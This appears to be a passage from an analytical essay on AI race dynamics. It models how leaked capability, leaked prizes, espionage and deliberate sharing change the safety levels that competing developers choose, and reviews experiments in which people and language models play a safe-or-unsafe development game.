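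Governments' and companies' beliefs about how long their lead will last may matter more than how long it would actually last. In March 2025, a month after the American advantage on Chatbot Arena fell below 2%, Google told the US government that the right policies would help America's lead endure. A developer that believes its lead can endure will race as hard as before, even if its advantage would quickly leak to rivals.

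## Which effect is larger: putting both into one model

To compare the gap effect with the prize effect, we need a model that contains both. Nobody appears to have published a race model in which an explicit share of capability leaks and developers also choose their own safety, though several recent models come close. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) lets a competitor decide how much to distil from an established company's model, but it is about competition for customers. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models technology spreading from a leading economy to a follower, but assumes that the AI works reliably. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how firms divide resources between speed and safety, and how market structure changes that choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms choose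 their speed but not how much safety they need. Gan covers leakage to a rival country in one paper and the incentives of competing labs in another.

The combined formulas below therefore extend Armstrong and colleagues' model and are not published results.

### The combined condition

Suppose a share λ of the gap leaks during the race and a share β of the winner's advantage reaches the loser afterwards, without making the winner worse off. Both developers expect this. The follower now has to make up a gap of only (1 − λ)Δ, but a safe loss is worth 1 − (1 − β)e to it. It gains by undercutting a leader with safety s only if

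s − (1 − λ)Δ > (1 − (1 − β)e)s.

The most safety that the leader can sustain is therefore

**s = min(1, (1 − λ)Δ/((1 − β)e))**.

If the leader starts below full safety, leakage makes the race safer only if β is larger than λ. When they are equal, the two effects cancel. In the running example (Δ = 0.4, e = 0.8), reducing both the gap and enmity by a quarter leaves a gap of 0.3 and an effective enmity of 0.6. Safety stays at 0.5 because the follower has to give up a quarter less safety to win, but also gains a quarter less from winning.

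If nobody receives the leaked part of the prize, leakage helps only if

(1 − λ)(1 − βe) > 1 − β.

This is much harder to satisfy. The table shows the leader's safety in the running example for both cases.

| Share of the gap that leaks (λ) | β = 0 | β = 0.25, loser gains | β = 0.5, loser gains | β = 0.25, nobody gains | β = 0.5, nobody gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
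| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

When a quarter of the gap leaks and nobody gains from the lost part of the prize, 62.5% of the winner's advantage has to disappear before the leader's safety returns to 0.5. At e = 1, no loss is large enough, because destroying part of the prize has no effect. The condition becomes (1 − λ)(1 − β) > 1 − β, which fails for any positive λ.

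The third possibility is that the leaked share passes from the winner to the loser, as when customers switch to an imitator. Leakage is then more likely to help. If a quarter of the gap leaks, only 18% of the advantage has to pass to the loser to restore the leader's safety to 0.5. If a quarter of the advantage leaks as well, the leader's safety rises to 0.6.

So equal leakage can raise safety, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on who ends up with the prize. In the case where safety is unchanged, the size of the lead doesn't matter much. Averaged over all the gaps that chance might produce, with μ = 2 and e = 0.8, the risk of disaster is 35% both without leakage and when half of the gap and half of the prize leak. If only the gap leaks, the risk is 59%, and if only the prize leaks, it is 19%.

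A leader with more lead than it needs for full safety, by contrast, has nothing to gain from a smaller prize, so leakage can only harm it. The harm begins once (1 − λ)Δ falls below (1 − β)e.

### Before or after the finish

Theft before anyone has built the decisive system mostly raises λ, while a copy that spreads afterwards mostly raises β. This explains why people can reach opposite conclusions about the same security problem.

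*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* considers the period before the race ends. Because espionage tends to shrink the leader's lead, it suggests that people concerned about safety may have reason to oppose espionage even if they don't care which lab wins. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that adversaries who steal model weights could erase years of technological advantage and make the race worse.

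The Effective Altruism Forum post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests one plausible way that better security could encourage racing. If the loser can steal the winner's weights after the race, the winner won't stay ahead for long, so there is less reason to race, and better security would restore that reason. The post doesn't claim that security is harmful overall.

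Each argument is correct when considered alone, but a lab with poor security before it finishes usually has poor security afterward too. We therefore need to know which effect is larger.

To compare the effects roughly, suppose leaks close the same proportion of the remaining gap every month, both during and after the race. Without leaks, the winner would benefit equally from its advantage each month for some number of months. With leaks, that benefit shrinks in proportion to the gap. The loser gains what leaks, and the winner keeps it too. During the race, every month of leakage counts in full, because only the gap at the end decides who wins. After the race, the winner gets most of the benefit in the early months, before much has leaked. For slow leaks, β therefore exceeds λ only if the benefit lasts more than twice as long as the time left in the race.

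When capability leaks faster, the payoff period must be even longer for β to match λ. At Gan's rate of 10.6% a month, λ is 47% in a race with six months left, and the payoff period must be about 14 months. With a year left, λ is 72% and the period must be about 33 months. A winner that could turn its lead into permanent dominance within three months would lose only about 14% of its advantage to leakage.

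Persistent weak security is therefore more likely to reduce safety if the decisive system is far from being built or the winner can act quickly. It is more likely to improve safety if the system is close to being built and the winner needs years to profit from its lead.

Sytsma gives another reason why β might be small. The model tracks separate gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Stolen weights directly close only the quality gap, because the thief still has to build data centres and put the system to work. In some of Sytsma's simulations, diffusion erodes the early lead. In others, the leader learns from using its AI and reinvests the profits in hardware, so a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. In those cases, a theft after the finish might hardly reduce the prize.

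Sytsma also finds that a follower's countermeasures work much better while the economic gap is still small. If the same is true of theft, followers have a reason to steal early, when theft raises λ more.

The effect of a security improvement depends on which leaks it stops and on who gains or loses from the leaked prize. In the running example, if half of the gap and half of the prize leak to the loser at no cost to the winner, the leader's safety is 0.5. Stopping every leak leaves it at 0.5, because this removes two effects that cancel out, while stopping only the leaks before the finish raises it to 1. If nobody gains from the leaked prize, stopping every leak raises safety from 0.3 to 0.5, but if the prize passes from the winner to the loser, it lowers safety from 1 to 0.5.

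In this model, the best arrangement would be tight security until someone has built the decisive system, followed by rapid spread of its capability to rivals. This would be hard to achieve because developers would have to believe during the race that the winner's advantage will leak, while the winner would have a strong incentive to keep its security tight. The model also ignores any danger from the copies that the losers would then run.

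### When luck affects who wins

The exact cancellation comes from a race in which the higher score always wins. Roussel and colleagues provide a smoother contest in which to test it. Their two states either pause, at a safety level of 1, or race, at 0.85. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

Here σ (sigma) stands for uncertainty about the technology. It has the same role as luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, and σ = 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10. A state that races while its rival pauses adds 0.15 to its score, equal to the safety it gives up.

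A state gets 1 from a safe win and 1 − W from a safe loss, and both states get −C from a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, which Roussel and colleagues say depends partly on spillovers from the winner's technology. Prize leakage that helps the loser without hurting the winner therefore multiplies W by 1 − β. C is the severity of a catastrophe, which is worth 0 when C = 0, as in the basic model, and −1 when C = 1, as far below 0 as a safe win is above it.

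Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

When W is smaller, the threat of a less severe catastrophe is enough to make pausing serve a state's own interest. Moderate uncertainty also makes pausing sensible under a wider range of conditions, because neither state can be confident of winning by racing.

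They do not study leakage during the race, but their formulas make it easy to add. A leader whose rival is racing will pause if

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (exp((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × q − 1,

where s = 0.85 is the safety level of a racing state and q is the follower's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Capability leakage raises q, so a catastrophe has to be worse before the leader pauses. Prize leakage lowers W, which has the opposite effect.

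With σ = 0.1 and the running example's gap of 0.4, the leader wins 98% of the time and pauses at any C of 0 or more. A gap of 0.2 is more informative. If W = 0.8, the follower's chance is 11.9%, and the leader's threshold is

(0.85 × 0.8/0.15) × (exp(1.5) − 1) × 0.119 − 1 = 0.88.

If half the gap leaks, the follower's chance of winning rises to 26.9% and the leader's threshold for pausing rises to 3.24. If half of the winner's advantage leaks instead, the leader's threshold falls just below 0, so the leader pauses however mild the catastrophe. If half of each leaks, the threshold is 1.12. The follower has its own threshold for pausing when the leader pauses. The table combines the two thresholds and shows what happens at C = 1.

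| What leaks | Leader pauses against a racing follower if C is at least | Follower pauses alongside the leader if C is at least | Outcome at C = 1 | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 2.65 | Subversion | 6% |
| Half the gap | 3.24 | 2.03 | Preemption | 15% |
| Half the winner's advantage | 0 | 0.82 | Safe Harmony | 0% |
| Half of both | 1.12 | 0.51 | Trust | 0% or 15% |

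As expected, capability leakage alone makes the leader give up its pause, and prize leakage alone makes the follower join the pause. Together, the two effects don't cancel but produce two stable outcomes, one where both states pause and one where both race. The risk then depends on whether the states trust each other.

The leader becomes slightly more willing to race, because halving the gap more than doubles the follower's chance of winning, while halving W only halves what is at stake. But for small, equal leaks, the gap effect on the leader is larger than the prize effect only if the leader's initial chance of winning is above about 78%, because a leader that was almost certain to win has much more security to lose than one that was only slightly ahead.

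The follower becomes much more willing to pause, because both kinds of leakage push it that way. A closer follower is more likely to win without racing, so racing puts more potential safe wins at risk. At C = 2, this makes equal leakage clearly beneficial. The leader pauses with or without leakage, but the follower switches from racing to pausing, and the risk falls from 6% to zero.

These changes are abrupt because developers can choose only between a pause and a race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, developers can choose any safety level, so the changes are smoother. The next table applies that version's conditions to the running example. As before, leakage gives the loser half the value of the prize without reducing what the winner gets.

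| Decisiveness m | Risk without leakage | Risk if half of both leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 3% |
| 10 | 56% | 39% |
| 20 | 59% | 55% |
| no limit | 50% | 50% |

Equal leakage helps most when luck matters a lot, and the two effects cancel only when luck disappears. With more luck, a shorter lead does less to increase the temptation to cut safety, but a smaller prize still reduces what each developer can gain from winning. At m = 5, equal leakage reduces the risk from 39% to 36% even if nobody receives the leaked half of the prize.

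The basic model's rule that β must exceed λ is therefore too strict for a race that involves a lot of luck, at least in these examples. The examples also assume that developers know both shares exactly.

### Why Gan's two results seem to disagree

Gan's two papers from November 2026 seem to give opposite advice. In "Agreements Have a Clock", halving the leakage rate makes the world safer. In "Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI", the world is safer if labs publish all their capability findings immediately.

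The sign of the effect changes because of how developers respond to incentives. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower always runs at full speed, so anything it learns from the leader can only make it faster. In Gan's model of competing labs, each lab chooses how much computing power to put into capability research, and the effect of publication comes entirely from labs choosing to put in less.

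Suppose the labs published everything but kept half of their computing power in capability research. In Gan's model, the speed of the shared frontier depends on the labs' average research share, so the frontier would advance as fast as before and the risk would stay at 75%. In reality, labs that could build on each other's findings would probably advance faster, which could make publication harmful.

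Gan's publication result requires developers to respond, but it also depends on who receives the findings. In the two-country model, the follower learns from the leader, but the leader learns nothing from the follower. If that follower could choose its speed, it would still have a reason to work fast, because it could overtake the leader and keep its own discoveries to itself. Labs that publish everything have no such reason, because each discovery reaches all of them at once.

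This holds only if sharing is complete and immediate, since delays and private research bring back part of the contest. Gan points out that monitoring how much computing power each lab spends on safety would not have the same effect as publication, because monitoring does not make any findings public.

The two results also conflict if both apply in the same world. Labs that publish everything choose to spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research. In Gan's model of two countries, a leading country that went this slowly would fall behind its foreign follower after about 13.6 months. That figure assumes the usual leakage rate of 10.6% a month, and open publication would presumably help the follower catch up sooner. Gan accepts that sharing only among domestic labs would need some limit on foreign access. Without one, publishing everything would remove the race inside the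 leading country but could let the follower overtake it, unless the follower published and slowed down too.

Neither paper covers partial leakage, and its risk can't be found by interpolating between no leakage and full publication. In the combined formula, safety depends on how much of the gap and how much of the winner's advantage leak to the loser. In the running example, the leader's safety is 0.25 if 90% of the gap and 80% of the advantage leak, but 1 if 80% of the gap and 90% of the advantage leak. When everything leaks, the formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

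Most real leakage falls between Gan's two cases. Distillation, for example, is partial and delayed, and a developer that distils may keep its own improvements private, like the follower in the model of two countries. But real followers also decide how much to spend and how many risks to take, as the labs do in the other model. A better test would keep the partial, one-way leak and let the follower choose its speed. Which effect is larger would depend partly on how much the follower expects to gain by finishing first.

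## When the follower takes the risks: distant rivals and deliberate sharing

A follower that expects to lose has less reason to be careful than one that still has a good chance of winning. In the basic model this rarely matters, because a follower far behind can't win however many precautions it skips. But if a follower can win from behind, the race may be most dangerous when the gap is fairly wide, and leakage that closes the gap could make the race safer.

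### A race in which developers can wait

Stafford and colleagues explore this possibility in "Safety Not Guaranteed", a working paper about two states racing for a risky technology. Each state's knowledge of the technology ranges from level 1 to level 3. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level, so a follower can catch up through luck. Each state knows the other's level and decides whether to deploy the technology now or wait to understand it better.

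A state that deploys also chooses how powerful a version to use. President Eisenhower made a similar choice when he let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without first reaching him. This made the weapons more effective, but he knew it also made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. More powerful versions are more likely to win. If both states deploy in the same period, the more powerful version goes first, and ties are broken at random. The risk of disaster is highest when a state deploys the most powerful version it can build, and lower when it deploys a version one level below that. At level 3, deployment is completely safe and always works.

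Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and a rival's safe win −e. These are the basic model's payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so enmity means the same in both models.

### Why a follower gambles

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the follower at level 1. The follower can build only the weaker version, and deploying it takes the follower to the limit of its knowledge. The leader can deploy an equally powerful version with much less risk, because it understands the technology better.

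If both states learn slowly, the follower's decision is fairly simple. Attempts with equally powerful versions are equally likely to end the race, whoever makes them. If the follower joins in, it will make half of the attempts that end the race, and the leader will make the other half. This benefits the follower if one of its own attempts does it less harm, on average, than one of the leader's:

follower's disaster risk < leader's disaster risk + e × leader's chance of winning.

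In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge has an 11% risk of disaster, and deploying one level below it has a 1% risk. Suppose an attempt with the weaker version ends the race 14% of the time, in a win or a disaster. The leader then wins with 13% of its attempts and the follower with 3%. At an enmity of 0.9, the right side is 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.13 = 0.127, which is more than 0.11, so the follower deploys even though it is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. At an enmity of 0.5, the right side is 0.075 and the follower waits.

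If the follower reaches level 2, it can deploy the same version as the leader, with the same 1% risk of disaster and a 13% chance of winning. A more powerful version would raise its risk of disaster to 11% but its chance of winning only to 14%, so both states choose the safer option.

A follower with very little chance of winning waits too. If an attempt with the weaker version ends the race only 12% of the time, the follower wins with 1% of its attempts and the leader with 11%. At an enmity of 0.9, the right side is then 0.109, just too low for the follower to gamble.

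The table shows the risk of disaster over the whole race in these three cases, calculated from Stafford and colleagues' model with a 1% chance of learning in each period.

| Enmity | Follower's chance of winning per attempt | Follower's choice while behind | Risk while it is behind | Risk once it is level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 1% | Waits | 8% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 3% | Deploys | 41% | 7% |

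Catching up makes almost no difference in the first two rows, because learning is so slow that the race usually ends before anyone reaches level 3. Catching up can do more harm when learning is faster. In another of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and each state has a 25% chance of learning per period. If deploying at the limit of one's knowledge has a 22% risk of disaster, neither state deploys while one is ahead, and the total risk is about 4%. Once they are level, neither is willing to wait for the other, and the total risk rises to 9%.

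Stafford and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more generally, under certain conditions on the risks and the speed of learning. A level race is safer than one with a gap if enmity, multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the weaker version ends the race, exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, a level race is riskier, unless enmity is so low that both states wait for level 3 and there is no risk.

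The basic model gives a different answer because its follower has to make up the whole gap by cutting safety. In "Safety Not Guaranteed", a follower's attempt can succeed however far ahead the leader is. That assumption fits a technology that works as soon as someone deploys it successfully, such as a new weapon. It fits less well if the leader can block or outperform whatever the follower deploys.

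### When leakage lowers the risk

In this model, leakage makes the race safer if it lets a follower that would otherwise take risks catch up with the leader. This requires high enmity and a follower whose current technology has a reasonable chance of winning. In the last row of the table, a leak that raised the follower to level 2 would cut the risk from 41% to 7%.

The effect on safety also depends on what leaks. In the model, knowledge lets a state build more powerful versions and makes each version safer to use. Stolen weights might give a follower a more powerful version without the knowledge needed to use it safely, so it would still be deploying at the limit of what it knows. The model's prediction is more plausible if the follower also gets the leader's test results and operating methods.

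A smaller leak can make the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues expect a follower that had given up to become more reckless as it starts to catch up. They consider a future in which cyber espionage leaves great powers with few secrets. Hostile rivals would take fewer risks once they were equally capable, but followers that previously had no chance would become capable enough to take risks. A leader with a temporary advantage would also have a reason to use it quickly, before making the technology safe.

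But a leader that expects the follower to catch up does not always hurry. In some of their examples, the opposite of the gap effect occurs, and the leader doesn't deploy at all while it is ahead. It expects both states to be cautious once they are level, so it loses less if the follower catches up.

Leaked safety knowledge can also increase the total risk. In the example with enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys while there is a gap. If safety research reduced the risk of deploying at the limit of one's knowledge from 22% to 16%, both states would immediately deploy the most powerful versions they had, and the total risk would rise from 4% to 17%. A large enough improvement would lower the total risk again. At high enmity, states may already be deploying their most powerful versions, so safety research is more likely to help.

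These results have three limitations. When the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the least risk, and real rivals might not coordinate on it. The model also fixes the speed of learning, so a state can't respond to a leak by investing more in research. With only three levels, the model can't show how small a gap has to be before a hostile follower becomes cautious. Stafford and colleagues advise other countries not to treat widening or narrowing the gap between great powers as the best policy, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

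### Sharing in return for restraint

A leader can also deliberately share some of its knowledge and ask for something in return. Stafford and Trager study this kind of bargain in "The IAEA Solution". The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't building weapons with it.

Their model also has two states, but research costs money and each state chooses whether to do any. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Every discovery is useful in itself and might also lead to transformative AI, which benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other. The leader can share any discovery that the follower lacks.

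Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, the agreement ends for good and the race begins.

Both states can benefit. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the follower gets a steady supply of useful technology without paying for research. Accidents are also rarer, because only the leader experiments and the follower receives technology that has already been tested. Stafford and Trager suggest that an agreement could require the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date. This would work like an agreed release delay.

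The leader can't simply pay the follower to stay out of the race. The follower would learn nothing while the leader kept advancing, so the gap would grow until the follower was too far behind to race and the leader no longer had a reason to pay. The follower can foresee this, so it would start racing before that point. The leader can predict this in turn and would stop paying even earlier. By the same reasoning, each state wants to quit before the other does, and the agreement collapses before it starts. A single large payment doesn't solve the problem, because the follower could take the money and race anyway.

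Sharing technology avoids this because the follower never loses its ability to race, so the leader has to keep its promise for as long as that threat remains. Payments fail in this way mainly when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is still far off. In some other cases, payments work but sharing doesn't.

### Why the gap has to be the right size

Stafford and Trager find that when a lot is at stake, a sharing agreement may work only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. If the follower is very close, it would rather try to win. If it is far behind, the leader is confident of winning anyway and doesn't want to give its discoveries away.

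In the main example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone and 0.45 to each state if they share it. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period. After one state reaches transformative AI, it gains 1 per period and the other loses 4. The follower rejects the bargain when it is one discovery behind, and the leader rejects it when the gap is three or more, so both accept only when the gap is two.

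Lower stakes don't necessarily make agreement easier. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the follower would accept an agreement at any gap, but the leader has so little to fear from a race that it never shares. If discoveries are not very valuable in themselves, a follower far enough behind gives up research even without an agreement.

The example suggests that leakage could make an agreement possible or prevent one. If the gap is three, leaking one discovery to the follower narrows it to two, and the leader becomes willing to negotiate. But if the gap is already two, the same leak encourages the follower to race.

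Stafford and Trager find that the agreement can sometimes survive even though the leader can't detect the follower's secret research, for example because accidents would do serious harm or transformative AI is a long way off. In some cases it can also survive when the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, but the leader then has to share on a fixed schedule. A run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing to share, which ends the agreement even if neither state cheated.

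Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet proposals banned only the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building them within a decade. The final treaty promised these countries access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

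It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from sharing, because the United States and the Soviet Union also protected many of their allies, who therefore had less need for weapons of their own. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of the same studies found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Sharing could backfire more easily with AI, because the discoveries that make today's systems useful may also be steps towards the system that the follower has agreed not to build.

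### How agreed sharing differs from theft

In the sharing model, the follower stops its own research in return for the leader's discovery, and the gap between them stays constant. A follower may instead steal the same discovery without promising anything. It can then continue its research, so the gap narrows and both states continue to cause accidents.

The leader also decides what to share. It can hand over older discoveries that it has tested, with instructions for using them safely, and hold back its latest work. A thief may prefer the latest work, which the leader understands least, and may not get the instructions.

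Theft can also make a later agreement harder to reach. If a follower can steal a technology, the threat to stop sharing it means little, so the leader has less to offer in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager similarly argue that limiting the spread of dangerous technologies preserves the value of sharing them under an agreement. Good security can therefore make deliberate sharing more useful in bargaining.

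### How people play from behind

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers some evidence on whether people take more risks when they are behind. Each participant played the head of a technology company competing with one other company. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Each earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round.

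The player who had advanced furthest won another 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A setback wiped out everything a player had earned in the race, but only those who won or tied could suffer one. A player who was certain to lose could therefore earn more in every round by choosing unsafe development, with no risk of a setback.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The opponent's last move mattered more than these differences in risk. In the paper's main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe and the player had just played safe.

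This result may partly reflect that some pairs were more reckless than others. The researchers had also planned in advance an analysis that accounted for each pair's general tendency towards unsafe play. In that analysis, the increase in the odds fell to about 1.3 times and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.057).

The evidence on position is weaker, because the apparent effect of a lead depended on both players' most recent moves. In a simpler analysis that didn't account for those moves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. The paper's title, "Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development", therefore overstates the evidence.

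It is also hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the player's own tendencies in this game. An unsafe choice moves a player half a step further than a safe one, so a player who is a full step ahead must have made two more unsafe choices than the opponent. Leaders may keep making unsafe choices because they were already inclined to, whatever effect being ahead has on them.

### Language models in the same game

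*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe choices among the seven models in the main comparison ranged from 17% (GPT-5-nano) to 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development 33% of the time, and humans did so 56% of the time. Individual people also varied much more than different runs of the same model.

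The researchers examined the effect of position in races with three to five companies, using two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%, so its position hardly mattered.

The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. When prompts described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suggest this is because unsafe choices had put it in the lead, the same difficulty as in the human experiment.

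It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22%. The researchers didn't give this test to the larger models, which may have done better. Even so, the results are poor evidence about how companies or governments would behave.

Neither study varies leakage. They also can't test the reasoning in "Safety Not Guaranteed", because in both, one player's setback never harms the other and waiting doesn't make later development safer.

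A better experiment would move randomly chosen trailing players forward partway through the race, so that earlier behaviour didn't determine who benefited. It could compare both players' choices with those in races where nothing leaked. To test whether followers become more careful as they catch up, it would also need a disaster that wipes out both players' earnings, and knowledge that makes the same move safer for a player who waits.

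## Espionage as information: knowing the lead, and the hostility spying causes

In the race experiments, every player could see who was ahead. Real developers often have to guess, and finding out is one reason to spy. Even if no capability leaks, a spy's report on how far a project has got may change how much safety each side chooses. If the victim discovers the spy, hostility between the two sides (enmity, e) may also rise.

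### What happens when a lead becomes known

When each of two developers knows only its own capability, the basic model gives each a safety level of x/(1 + e), where x is its capability and e is enmity. If enmity is 0.8, a leader with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.67, however strong its rival is.

If both developers then learn the gap, the leader's safety becomes Δ/e, capped at 1. A follower with a capability of 0.3 is too far behind to threaten the leader, which can now take full precautions. A follower at 1.1 is so close that the leader's safety drops to 0.125. In general, unless the leader was already taking full precautions, learning the gap raises the leader's safety if the follower has less than 1/(1 + e) of the leader's capability (56% here) and lowers it if the follower is closer.

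Spying often informs only one side. The table shows the risk of disaster in that case when the leader's capability is 1.2, using an extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model that assumes the other side suspects nothing.

| Follower's capability | Each knows only its own | Both learn the gap | Only the follower learns it | Only the leader learns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 33% | 88% | 43% | 29% |
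| 0.8 | 33% | 50% | 73% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

A leader that spies on its follower makes the race safer in every row, because it learns how much safety it can add and still win. A follower that spies on the leader learns how much safety it must give up to win. At 0.8, it can win with a safety level just under 0.27, and winning that way is worth twice as much to it as losing. The leader would defend its position by cutting its own safety to 0.5, but it doesn't know it needs to. At 1.1, the follower can win while staying fairly careful, so secret spying is much less dangerous than a gap that both sides can see.

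These figures hold only if the victim is unaware of the spying. A leader that believes a spy has reported its position may cut its safety in advance, even if there is no spy.

### How luck changes the result

Emery-Xu and colleagues ask which of the basic model's three knowledge conditions is most dangerous on average when luck partly determines who wins. They call the conditions unknown (neither state knows even its own capability), private (each state knows only its own) and public (each state knows both).

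They prove that, as in the basic model, the unknown condition is never more dangerous than the private one. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would help or hurt it. But spying usually moves a race from private towards public information, and whether that makes the race safer depends on decisiveness, m. In their simulation with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

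In the basic model, which has no element of luck, public information is more dangerous only when capabilities vary widely. At the simulation's values, that model's formulas give a risk of about 49% for both conditions, so the extra danger from public information is greatest when decisiveness is high but not unlimited.

When luck plays a larger part in deciding the race, the race is safer whether capabilities are public or private, but the effect is greater when they are public. Two states that know they are equally capable also know that a small change in either's safety would shift the odds a lot. As luck matters more, that shift shrinks, and both quickly become more careful. A state that knows only its own capability has to consider rivals that could be far ahead, far behind or anywhere between. Most of these possible rivals are not especially close, so a little more luck hardly changes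 its choice of safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is better early in a technology's development, when progress is unpredictable, and that secrecy is safer in the final stages. A spy's report could therefore do good at first and harm later, when states have the strongest reason to spy. Acting on this conclusion also requires someone to judge how decisive the race has become.

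The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use fit this account only loosely. They treat Sputnik, the first satellite, as a case of public information about a small gap. The Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, and the United States, which had not been in a great hurry, launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without provoking a race.

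The missile race of the same period is their example of private information about a gap that seemed large. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles but offered no proof, and the US Air Force expected hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to America's 40. Credible information might have prevented the rush, but the United States kept building after it learned of its mistake and had over 1,000 missiles by 1965.

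The atomic bomb project raises the same doubt, because learning that a rival is failing doesn't automatically slow a project that already has money, staff and a schedule. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to promote the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But according to the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become obvious.

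### Hidden progress during a slowdown

When developers can respond to each other over time, information has another use, because it lets them enforce an agreement.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can slow down together by keeping to the pace of safety research. A firm that breaks this slowdown goes undetected for a deployment lag of L months. It gains a hidden lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. With a lag of six months and safety research at half speed, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. The rival then races too but never closes the gap, so the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster ends them.

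Whether this temptation ends the slowdown depends on how dangerous it is for development to outrun safety research. Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, safety research runs at half speed, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. The paper's formulas then give the following limits.

| Yearly risk of disaster while ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which the slowdown can hold |
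|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10 months |
| 7.5% | 32 months |
| 10% or more | Any |

The exact numbers have no empirical basis, but they show how sensitive the result is. Cutting the lag from nine months to three would make a slowdown possible at 5.5%, but would make no difference at 4% or 12%. A short lag also doesn't guarantee restraint, since joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

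A leak that reveals a firm's progress shortens the lag before its rival reacts, without giving the rival any capability. It can therefore support a slowdown, even in a race where the same information would be harmful without a slowdown. But the leak deters the firm only if the firm expects it, so a secret spy helps the rival react sooner without deterring the firm. The paper suggests that firms openly let an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal research.

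The lag model also assumes that a system creates neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. But a lab that uses an undeployed model to speed up its own research benefits immediately and may put others at risk. Labs would then be more tempted to hide their progress than the formulas imply.

Faster detection can even undermine restraint when firms distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, studies firms that can stop developing for good but learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. Each firm also fears that its rival is a type that never stops. In one example, a firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being rational. The delay has the following effects, with its length measured against the average time that racing would take to cause a disaster.

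- If the average delay is more than about 2.3 times as long, rational firms can agree to stop on the same date.
- If it is between 0.56 and 2.3 times as long, each prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Neither stops, and disaster is certain.
- If it is shorter still, a firm can afford to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

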